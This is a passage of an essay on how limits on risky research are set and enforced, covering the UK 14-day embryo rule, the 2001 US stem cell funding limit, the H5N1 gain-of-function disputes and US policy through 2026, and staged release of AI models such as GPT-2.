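A better reply is that a workable limit does not have to mark an exact moral boundary. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* finds it plausible, and close to most people's intuitions, that an embryo gains moral status gradually. A gradual change doesn't give legislators the fixed date they need. Similarly, people mature gradually, but a fixed voting age is fairer and easier to administer than assessing each voter's maturity. A parliamentary committee took a similar view of embryo law in 2005, judging the gradual approach the "most ethically sound and pragmatic solution",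 according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

This is a good argument for a fixed limit, but it isn't a reason to choose 14 days over 28, which is just as easy to count. It also doesn't answer people who believe that an embryo has the full rights of a person from fertilisation, and so think any research that destroys one is wrong even on day 1.

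### Laboratories reach the limit

In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, reported growing human embryos for almost two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* records that both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team was respecting an international norm. Its decision is better evidence of the rule's influence than compliance in the years when nobody could keep embryos alive long enough to break it.

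Pressure to change the rule grew slowly. At a workshop held after the 2016 papers, experts saw possible benefits in culturing embryos for longer but no reason to expect rapid progress. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded that Parliament would want a clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the 14-day limit in its guidelines. This removed some professional pressure to keep to the limit but could not change British law.

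BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that Peter Thompson, HFEA's chief executive, announced at a conference in 2024 that the regulator proposed extending the limit from 14 to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Many birth defects arise in the third and fourth weeks of development, which researchers call a "black box". They can study embryos in the laboratory before that period, and tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or abortion from later stages. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust adds that the limit has the hidden effect of discouraging projects that would come anywhere near day 14.

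In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further, recommending a maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to pass day 14 would have to justify a time limit for their own project, which HFEA would make an enforceable condition of the licence. *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026) reports that the council's working group spent 18 months on the review and consulted 110 members of the public. The group chose 30 days over 28 to give researchers a better chance of seeing the final closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. It also considered 56 days, by which time most major organs have formed, but found less public support for that limit.

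The new limit needs a different justification from the old one. In 1984, those concerned only about pain suggested stopping before the neural tube began to close, as a precaution. Its closure is now one of the main things researchers want to observe. Robin Lovell-Badge, the stem cell biologist who spoke at the GESDA summit, says an embryo at 30 days is still a long way from being able to feel anything. If he is right, pain is not a reason to stop at day 14, but Warnock's committee did not choose that date because of pain.

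Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, told the same reporters that the prospect of discoveries cannot justify removing an ethical boundary. He points out that doctors may not destroy groups of brain cells in a living volunteer, even if the volunteer consents and medicine would certainly learn from it. His argument is strongest against scientists who treat feasibility as a reason to move a limit, since a limit that moved whenever laboratories reached it would restrict very little. But Britain is revising its law in a reasonable way, because its laboratories have had to stop at day 14 for the ten years since the 2016 experiments and the proposed change has been through public consultation.

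Only Parliament can change the limit, as HFEA acknowledges. PoliticsHome noted in 2026 that the government had not formally responded to the wider reforms HFEA proposed in 2023. The 14-day rule was therefore still in force in December 2026.

### Embryos that nobody fertilised

Scientists can make stem cells assemble into structures that resemble early embryos. These stem-cell-based embryo models could let researchers study early development without using donated embryos, but the 14-day rule suits them badly. The original Act started its count on the day when a laboratory mixed egg and sperm, a step that isn't used to make a model. Parliament changed the starting point in 2008 to the day when the process of creating the embryo began. A model's age in days could still be a poor measure of its development, because a model might resemble a later stage without having passed through all the earlier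 ones.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which leaves open how closely a stem cell-based embryo model must resemble an embryo before the law applies. The Nuffield Council wants legislation that distinguishes models from embryos, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*. The council also wants to ban putting a model into the womb of a woman or an animal, and developing models that could feel pain or become aware.

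These rules concern what someone does with a model or what the model can do, so they would still make sense if the method of making it changed. The ban on transfer is easy to check, but the ban on awareness is not, because it brings back the problem that the Warnock committee avoided by counting days. Governments that control exports of quantum computers by the number of qubits have a related difficulty, since they also have to choose a figure to stand for what they fear.

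### The American funding limit of 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying disease and perhaps for replacing damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. This required destroying an embryo, and Congress had barred federal funding for that in 1995, so Thomson relied partly on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In 2000 the Clinton administration prepared to fund research on the resulting cells, provided that no federal money had been used to destroy the embryo.

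Bush announced a compromise on 9 August 2001. Federal agencies could fund research on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that all descend from one source and keep dividing. They could not fund the creation of new lines or research on lines created later. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money. It allowed the first federal grants in the field, but mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them poor candidates for treating patients.

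This limit was about as easy to check as the 14-day rule, because it also depended on a date, but it was much less popular with the people it affected. A scientist who used both approved and unapproved lines had to keep the federally funded work physically separate. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute complained of having to raise private money and set up another laboratory with new staff and equipment. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

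### Measuring the shortfall

To study the policy's effect on American stem cell research, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison. The policy did not cover that field, which was just as fashionable and had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two. Counting American stem cell papers before and after 2001 would not have isolated the policy's effect, because other countries were producing a growing share of all science anyway.

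The economists took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which a government review had listed before the policy, and 51 important papers on RNA interference. They counted how often later papers cited each one, up to 2007. A citation usually means that a researcher is building on the earlier work, or at least knows about it. They assigned each citing paper to the United States or the rest of the world by the address of its main contact author.

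In simplified form, they calculated this ratio for each year:

R = (US stem cell citations ÷ foreign stem cell citations) ÷ (US RNA interference citations ÷ foreign RNA interference citations)

If American papers supplied 100 citations for every 100 from abroad in RNA interference, but only 40 for every 100 in stem cells, R would be 0.4, a shortfall of 60 per cent. The full calculation also adjusted for each original paper's age and overall citation rate.

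| Year | R | Clearly below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.86 | No |
| 1999 | 0.64 | Weak evidence |
| 2000 | 0.89 | No |
| 2001 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 2002 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 2003 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2004 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2005 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 2006 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 2007 | 0.79 | No |

American output averaged about 41 per cent below what the comparison predicted from 2002 to 2007. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007.

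The richest universities recovered first. Output from the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level, while other institutions had only partly recovered by 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Teams with both American and foreign members fell behind only in 2001, while all-American teams fell furthest behind. State governments also promised money, but none paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

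The early shortfall is probably real, though its size is uncertain. When Furman and colleagues compared stem cell papers with other papers from the same journals, the shortfall for 2002 and 2003 was 46 per cent. When they compared them with papers on other kinds of stem cell research, it was 36 per cent and had disappeared by 2004, but they trusted this comparison less because scientists could move between those fields. R was also low in 1999, before Bush took office, so the two main fields may not have been perfectly matched. Much of the research published in 2001 must have begun before the August announcement. The economists suggest that scientists were already holding back because they didn't know what the new president would do, and accept that this uncertainty may have caused some of the shortfall.

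R also compares American laboratories with foreign ones, so it falls if the American ones slow down or the foreign ones speed up. It cannot measure how much knowledge the world lost, and the method could not detect a completely new line of research that cited none of the original papers.

### Why a later study found almost no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, looked at the whole decade and concluded instead that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total number of papers on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists based in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers they counted, the same share as in RNA interference.

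The two results can be reconciled. By Vakili and colleagues' count, researchers published only 42 papers in the field in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Most of the decade's papers came after the recovery, so a large percentage loss in those early years barely affects the decade's total. By 2007 American states were providing $250 million for this research, and almost 30 per cent of American papers had a foreign co-author. The policy did reduce American work on creating new cell lines, which it was meant to stop funding, but this work was less than a tenth of the field.

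The American case is good evidence that a funding limit can slow a field for a few years, and that researchers with rich donors or foreign partners can get round it. The 41 per cent figure would be a poor estimate of the effect of a ban, because private money does not make an illegal experiment legal. A field without wealthy donors might also recover more slowly from a funding limit. Counting papers cannot settle whether avoiding public support for the destruction of embryos was worth the delay.

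Vakili and colleagues give a rough indication of how stricter limits affect research. They identified ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, where laws or cultural norms constrained embryonic stem cell research throughout the period. These countries produced 25 per cent of papers on RNA interference and about 28 per cent of those on other stem cells, but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Some of that gap may reflect heavy investment by rivals such as Singapore and Israel. Even so, the gap lasted, and it is much larger than any visible in the American total.

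The same comparison is hard to make for the 14-day rule because so many countries adopted it that no large group of laboratories works without it. Until 2016, there was also no research past day 14 for the rule to prevent.

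## Flu virus experiments, where journals, funders and government each drew a line

British embryologists knew in advance when they had to stop, but the argument over bird flu experiments began in 2011, after two teams had finished theirs and sent the results to journals. American officials first tried to limit what the journals published. When that failed, they restricted funding, under rules they have rewritten several times, most recently in July 2026.

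### Bird flu that spread between ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that first killed people in Hong Kong in 1997. By the end of 2011 WHO had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and almost 60 per cent of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds, and it hardly ever passed between people. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily.

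Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo worked separately to settle the question, both with NIH money. Each produced a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case a virus's ability to spread or cause disease. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

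The 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people, although it probably killed no more than a few per cent of those it infected. A new virus could be worse if it spread as easily and was even a tenth as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be. Reviewers feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, or that the papers would show someone else how to make one. Nobody knew whether the ferret viruses would spread between people, and it would have been unethical to test this.

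### The board's advice and the researchers' pause

The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts it had set up in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board carried out prepublication review, meaning it inspected the papers before the journals published them, but it could only advise. In 2005 it had supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions of the ferret studies but remove the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat them.

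The editors were willing to consider this on one condition. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted a government plan for giving the missing parts to responsible scientists who asked for them.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules. As with Paul Berg's letter of 1974, the pause was voluntary and public. It lasted a year instead of 60 days. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who led the two teams, gave up less than it seemed because they already had their main results.

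### Why partial publication failed

The board's advice depended on managed access, which means giving sensitive data or methods only to vetted applicants. (Some AI researchers now propose this for protein-design data.) Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, checking the applicants and preventing them from passing the details on. Health officials in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where H5N1 was common in poultry, had a good claim to see the work, as did vaccine researchers and laboratories that monitored flu in animals. With hundreds of readers, the details would not have stayed secret for long.

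American law made the task harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to either classify federally funded basic research or leave it unrestricted, with little in between. Officials worried that members of the public could use the Freedom of Information Act to demand the withheld text. They also worried about export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. These laws generally exempt published research, so removing details from a paper could make it illegal to email them to a foreign colleague without a licence.

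Secrecy would also have been unfair to some of the countries most at risk, because they had supplied virus samples and would not have been allowed to read the resulting research. Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members had agreed on new terms for sharing viruses and benefits only in May 2011, and withholding the research would have been a poor start to that agreement.

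WHO called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The 22 participants, including both team leaders, preferred delayed full publication to immediate partial publication, and they supported extending the moratorium. Many of them were flu researchers and health officials, which probably tilted the group towards publication. But the practical objections to partial publication applied regardless of who raised them, because Fouchier had already spoken about the work in Malta, and reviewers and colleagues had copies of the papers. Managed access might have worked if a government had set up a system for it in advance.

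### The board changes its mind

The biosecurity board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

Some of the reasons were scientific. Many people thought the first drafts described viruses that were both contagious and lethal, but Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Kawaoka's virus had not killed ferrets either. Board members also received a confidential security briefing and heard unpublished data from flu surveillance. During the meeting, the government announced a new policy on dual-use research, which gave members some assurance that officials would catch similar projects earlier.

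Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, was not persuaded. In a letter that soon leaked, he complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. He may have been right about the agenda, but the board's options had also changed. The compromise it could recommend in December was unworkable by March, so members who still had doubts had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

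### A licence to send a manuscript abroad

Fouchier then needed an export licence from his own government. Dutch officials told him that sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, would count as exporting sensitive knowledge under European Union rules. The rules exempt basic scientific research, which Fouchier considered his work to be, but the officials thought it had a practical purpose. He first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest in April 2012 and received it within days.

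*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it should never have needed a licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set aside that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the center had needed one.

The licence requirement let the Dutch government block a paper that an American board had just approved for an American journal. It was also the only one of these interventions with legal force. The board could advise and WHO could convene a meeting, but Fouchier could have been prosecuted for ignoring the Dutch government.

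### From publication to funding

Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended, the US government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous germs. One condition for funding work like the ferret experiments was that the researchers expected to share the results widely. This was a sensible lesson from 2012, because a funder should find out whether a result would be too dangerous to publish before paying for it.

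Accidents prompted the next limit. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. It also admitted that one of its laboratories had shipped a sample of a milder flu virus without realising it was contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

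On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

Officials could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, so the ten projects were not necessarily harmless ones stopped by mistake. But some MERS researchers had been trying to develop laboratory animals for testing vaccines and drugs, which was very different from the work that had alarmed people in the ferret papers.

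The government replaced the pause with a review in December 2017. Funding agencies had to send any proposal likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus to a health department panel, which weighed the risks and benefits. The panel approved new flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018, but the public learned of the decision only when *Science* reported it in February 2019. By then the two men's disputed research had been on hold for more than four years.

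By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to qualify, or agencies may have been too slow to refer their own grants. Outsiders could not tell which, because the panel did not publish its deliberations.

### The policy of 2024 and the order of 2025

The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject much more political. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and NIH had paid for some coronavirus research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. In 2022 the biosecurity board considered extending review beyond germs with a high death rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) attribute this to Covid, which kills a small share of the people it infects but spread so easily that it caused a global disaster.

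The Biden administration released a new policy in May 2024. It subjected more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal that many scientists had opposed the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research institutions, still complained that the policy "vastly expands" the list of germs and experiments requiring review and would be a substantial burden.

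The policy had an unusual amount of support from both sides. In an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had wanted stricter rules since the ferret experiments, gave it an A minus, marking it down because the government would not tell the public much about the research it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

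On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June it told grant holders to search their existing projects for such work. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would terminate support for foreign projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for other such projects at least until a new policy was in place.

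The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took more than fourteen months.

### The funding ban of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban applies to research that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

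- making a germ or toxin more harmful
- weakening the body's immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives
- making it resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating a germ that has died out or been eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. The first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms, so the American funding ban now covers mirror life, which 38 scientists warned about in 2024.

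If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. The panel is supposed to answer within 90 days, or 30 in an urgent case. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to assess their own projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. Independent review is an improvement on the 2017 system, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it. The panel must also report its recommendations every year and name its members, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy.

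Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the rules. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. A researcher whose work unexpectedly crosses the line must stop and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such work can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

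Bhattacharya described the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of this research. Its opening paragraph rules out some studies "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says that some of this research will help to develop medicines and vaccines, and that readers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. If researchers have to weigh the benefits to decide whether the ban applies, the policy is closer to a strict risk assessment than to a red line.

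The policy barely restricts publication. Editors "could consider" closer review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but they don't have to. The policy also allows purely computational research, including the design of new germs, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern, but the ban takes effect when someone proposes to make the organism.

### Which projects stopped

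NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网 reports that about half of them involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists don't normally expect it to start a dangerous new epidemic. Other paused studies examined the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without using germs directly.

NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the paused work would stay paused until the agency had issued its own requirements and the review panel existed. The policy gives the deadline for this guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, so it falls in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance. Some of these projects have therefore probably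 lost well over a year.

Forty projects are a tiny share of what NIH funds, but the number doesn't include proposals that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal, or show how many of the projects were dangerous. A published list of the 40, with a reason for each pause, would help outsiders judge whether NIH chose well.

NIH is changing its other safety rules too. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of the 1975 Asilomar conference with a policy on all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

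### Did the ferret experiments help anyone?

Fouchier and Kawaoka expected their results to improve surveillance. If health officials knew which genetic changes helped bird flu spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from farms and markets and act sooner. The CDC compiled a list of worrying changes in H5N1, drawing on laboratory studies like these. Supporters also hoped the results would help governments choose which strains to make trial vaccines against.

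Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, an epidemiologist at Yale, argued in 2014 that these benefits were small. Few countries collected and analysed enough samples to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. A change that mattered in one strain might do nothing in another, and a virus could become contagious through changes nobody had seen in a laboratory. Vaccine makers need a strain close to the one infecting people, which an artificial virus may not resemble. Lipsitch and Galvani recommended safer methods, such as studying single viral proteins or samples from infected patients.

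The best argument for the experiments is that they showed H5N1 could become contagious between mammals. Before 2011 some virologists believed it could not, and governments might have relaxed their preparations as a result. However, officials needed only the conclusion to keep preparing, and the redacted papers would have included it. This benefit is therefore a better argument for doing the research than for publishing its methods.

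Opponents of enhancing viruses often say the money would do more good if spent on monitoring natural ones. American policy has made that harder too. When NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases in October 2026, it banned the network from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

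### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Galvani based their estimate of the danger on American accident records. High-security laboratories working with dangerous germs had reported four infections of staff in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 per cent for each laboratory each year. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so:

chance of at least one infection = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18 per cent

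They cited estimates that an infected worker would have at least a 10 per cent chance of starting a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two figures gives almost a 2 per cent chance that a decade of research would cause a pandemic.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that the safety record of ordinary high-security laboratories did not apply to his, which had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and a plan to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that an escape leading to further infections would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

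Fouchier was right that the average laboratory is a poor guide to the best ones, and 2 per cent may well be too high for Rotterdam. But his own figure is hard to believe, because it multiplies the small chances that each safeguard will fail, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. At CDC in 2014, one error defeated several safeguards at once, because staff did not know that H5N1 was in the sample and so had no reason to use the precautions for it.

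Research probably also caused at least one widespread outbreak. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to viruses from the 1950s, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The strain was fairly mild, and many older people were already immune.

The risk of deliberate misuse is harder to estimate. No attack using the 2012 papers is publicly known, but since such an attack would be rare, this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A terrorist would still need skill and equipment to use the papers, whereas an accident could happen during normal work at a competent laboratory. The accident risk is therefore a reason to limit the experiment itself, regardless of who reads the paper.

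### When a definition catches too much

Scientists on both sides of the debate about the danger largely agree that the recent American rules are vague. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in 2025 that Lipsitch cautiously supported the executive order, while several other experts feared that its broad wording would stop low-risk studies with high potential benefit. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says the ways officials could apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

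For example, a researcher who wants to know how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug may grow it with the drug and study the survivors. This can produce resistance to a useful treatment, the third outcome on the list. Whether the ban applies then depends on the second condition, the risk of serious consequences for society. One reviewer might approve the study because resistant tuberculosis already exists outside the laboratory, while another might refuse because a resistant strain could escape.

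The policy helps with this judgement by counting a potential outcome only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Gronvall objects, as 虎嗅网 reports, that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. A researcher who risks five years without federal money for guessing wrong has a strong reason to choose a different subject. Gronvall believes that the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. The policy's stated exemption for essential medical products makes that doubtful, but the penalties could still discourage such research.

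Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training than prohibit research that might help detect or treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That is reasonable for tuberculosis but less convincing for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because a single failure could kill more people than the research is likely to save.

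A list of named germs would be much easier to apply, and earlier American policies used one. But a list omits undiscovered and newly made viruses, so the government gave it up and now relies on judgements about risk. A compromise might be to keep the broad definition but publish worked examples of experiments that are clearly allowed, starting with the common ones on tuberculosis and antibodies.

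### Work that nobody in Washington pays for

Every American limit since 2013 has applied mainly to federally funded research. When its researchers were criticized in 2022 for experiments with an altered coronavirus, Boston University said it had not needed to clear the work with NIH because the university had paid for it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that experts who praised the 2024 policy as the clearest set of rules in the world still wanted Congress to extend it to all such research "regardless of funding source".

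The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring any university that receives federal life science money to check all its research, including privately funded work, for dangerous projects and report them to its main federal funder every year. Few large American universities could do without that money. By contrast, the 2001 stem cell policy did not cover privately funded work.

The rules still do not apply to a company with no federal grants. The government only encourages such a company to follow them and warns that refusal could count against it in later applications for federal money. In the policy, the government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

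The US government has less control over foreign laboratories. HHS, the US health department, has urged other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research. But the same policy cuts off US funding for research in countries of concern, including China. NIH could attach safety conditions to a grant in Rotterdam or Wuhan, but it loses that influence when it stops funding the work.

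## Machine learning, where authors and conferences decide what to release

The American policy of July 2026 does not restrict most purely computational research, and AI research is almost entirely computational. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data, the people who build a model usually decide how much of it to release, and conferences decide which papers to accept. Both have tried to set limits since 2019. But others can still build a model similar to one that was withheld, and authors can post a rejected paper online.

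### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

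It chose a staged release, which means publishing a result or model in steps and watching for misuse between them. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights, and larger ones tended to write better.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
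| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions before their release. OpenAI cited the small gain in score between the two largest versions as one reason for releasing the largest. The Middlebury Institute, another of the four, showed that misuse was at least possible by training GPT-2 further on extremist writings and getting it to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

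OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds, but it still had an obvious conflict of interest because the partners were studying its product.

OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The people they found discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and these discussions had declined by May. The staff saw a few explicit plans but no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

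OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The lack of visible misuse cannot show that the delay worked, because one would expect the same if the model had never been very dangerous.

### Two students copy the model

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own largest version.

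Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, and Google supplied computing time worth about $50,000. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy could work only if the model was hard to copy, and they had shown it wasn't. They also thought a public copy would help defenders, because large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

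OpenAI, by contrast, thought the delay had given researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, though it accepted that determined people could build such models themselves. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its timetable, partly to give the field a complete test of staged release.

The students were right that the delay offered little protection against anyone with money and some skill. Their argument about detection was weaker. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, and the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

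Staged release resembles what Collingridge recommended, since each step is a fairly small decision and the developer can stop before the next one if problems appear. But it cannot undo a step already taken. It also gives a developer no control over other developers, which mattered more in this case.

### From published weights to hosted models

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and instead let customers use the model through a hosted service from 2020. In 2023 it declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained it. Hosting has since become the usual way to offer the most capable models, although some developers still publish weights, as OpenAI did again for two models in 2025.

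Hosting protects a company's income as well as the public, so outsiders can't easily tell why a company withholds something. Hosting also depends on good security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a leak that early defeats most of the purpose of waiting.

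### NeurIPS asks authors about harm

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The leading one for AI is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Because acceptance helps a researcher's career, the organisers have some influence over how people work.

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a broader-impact statement on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers checked the statements, but the conference did not reject papers solely because of them.

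Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Only 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. The program chairs, who oversee paper selection, called the process "a successful and important addition", as quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

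*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects all 1,898 statements and summarises an earlier analysis of 300. In that sample, authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, but also about efficiency and robustness, which are ordinary selling points of a technical paper. The statements varied in how specific and certain they were. This may be partly due to the official guidance, which *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes as limited. It did cover what to write in a theoretical paper if the authors foresaw no effect on society.

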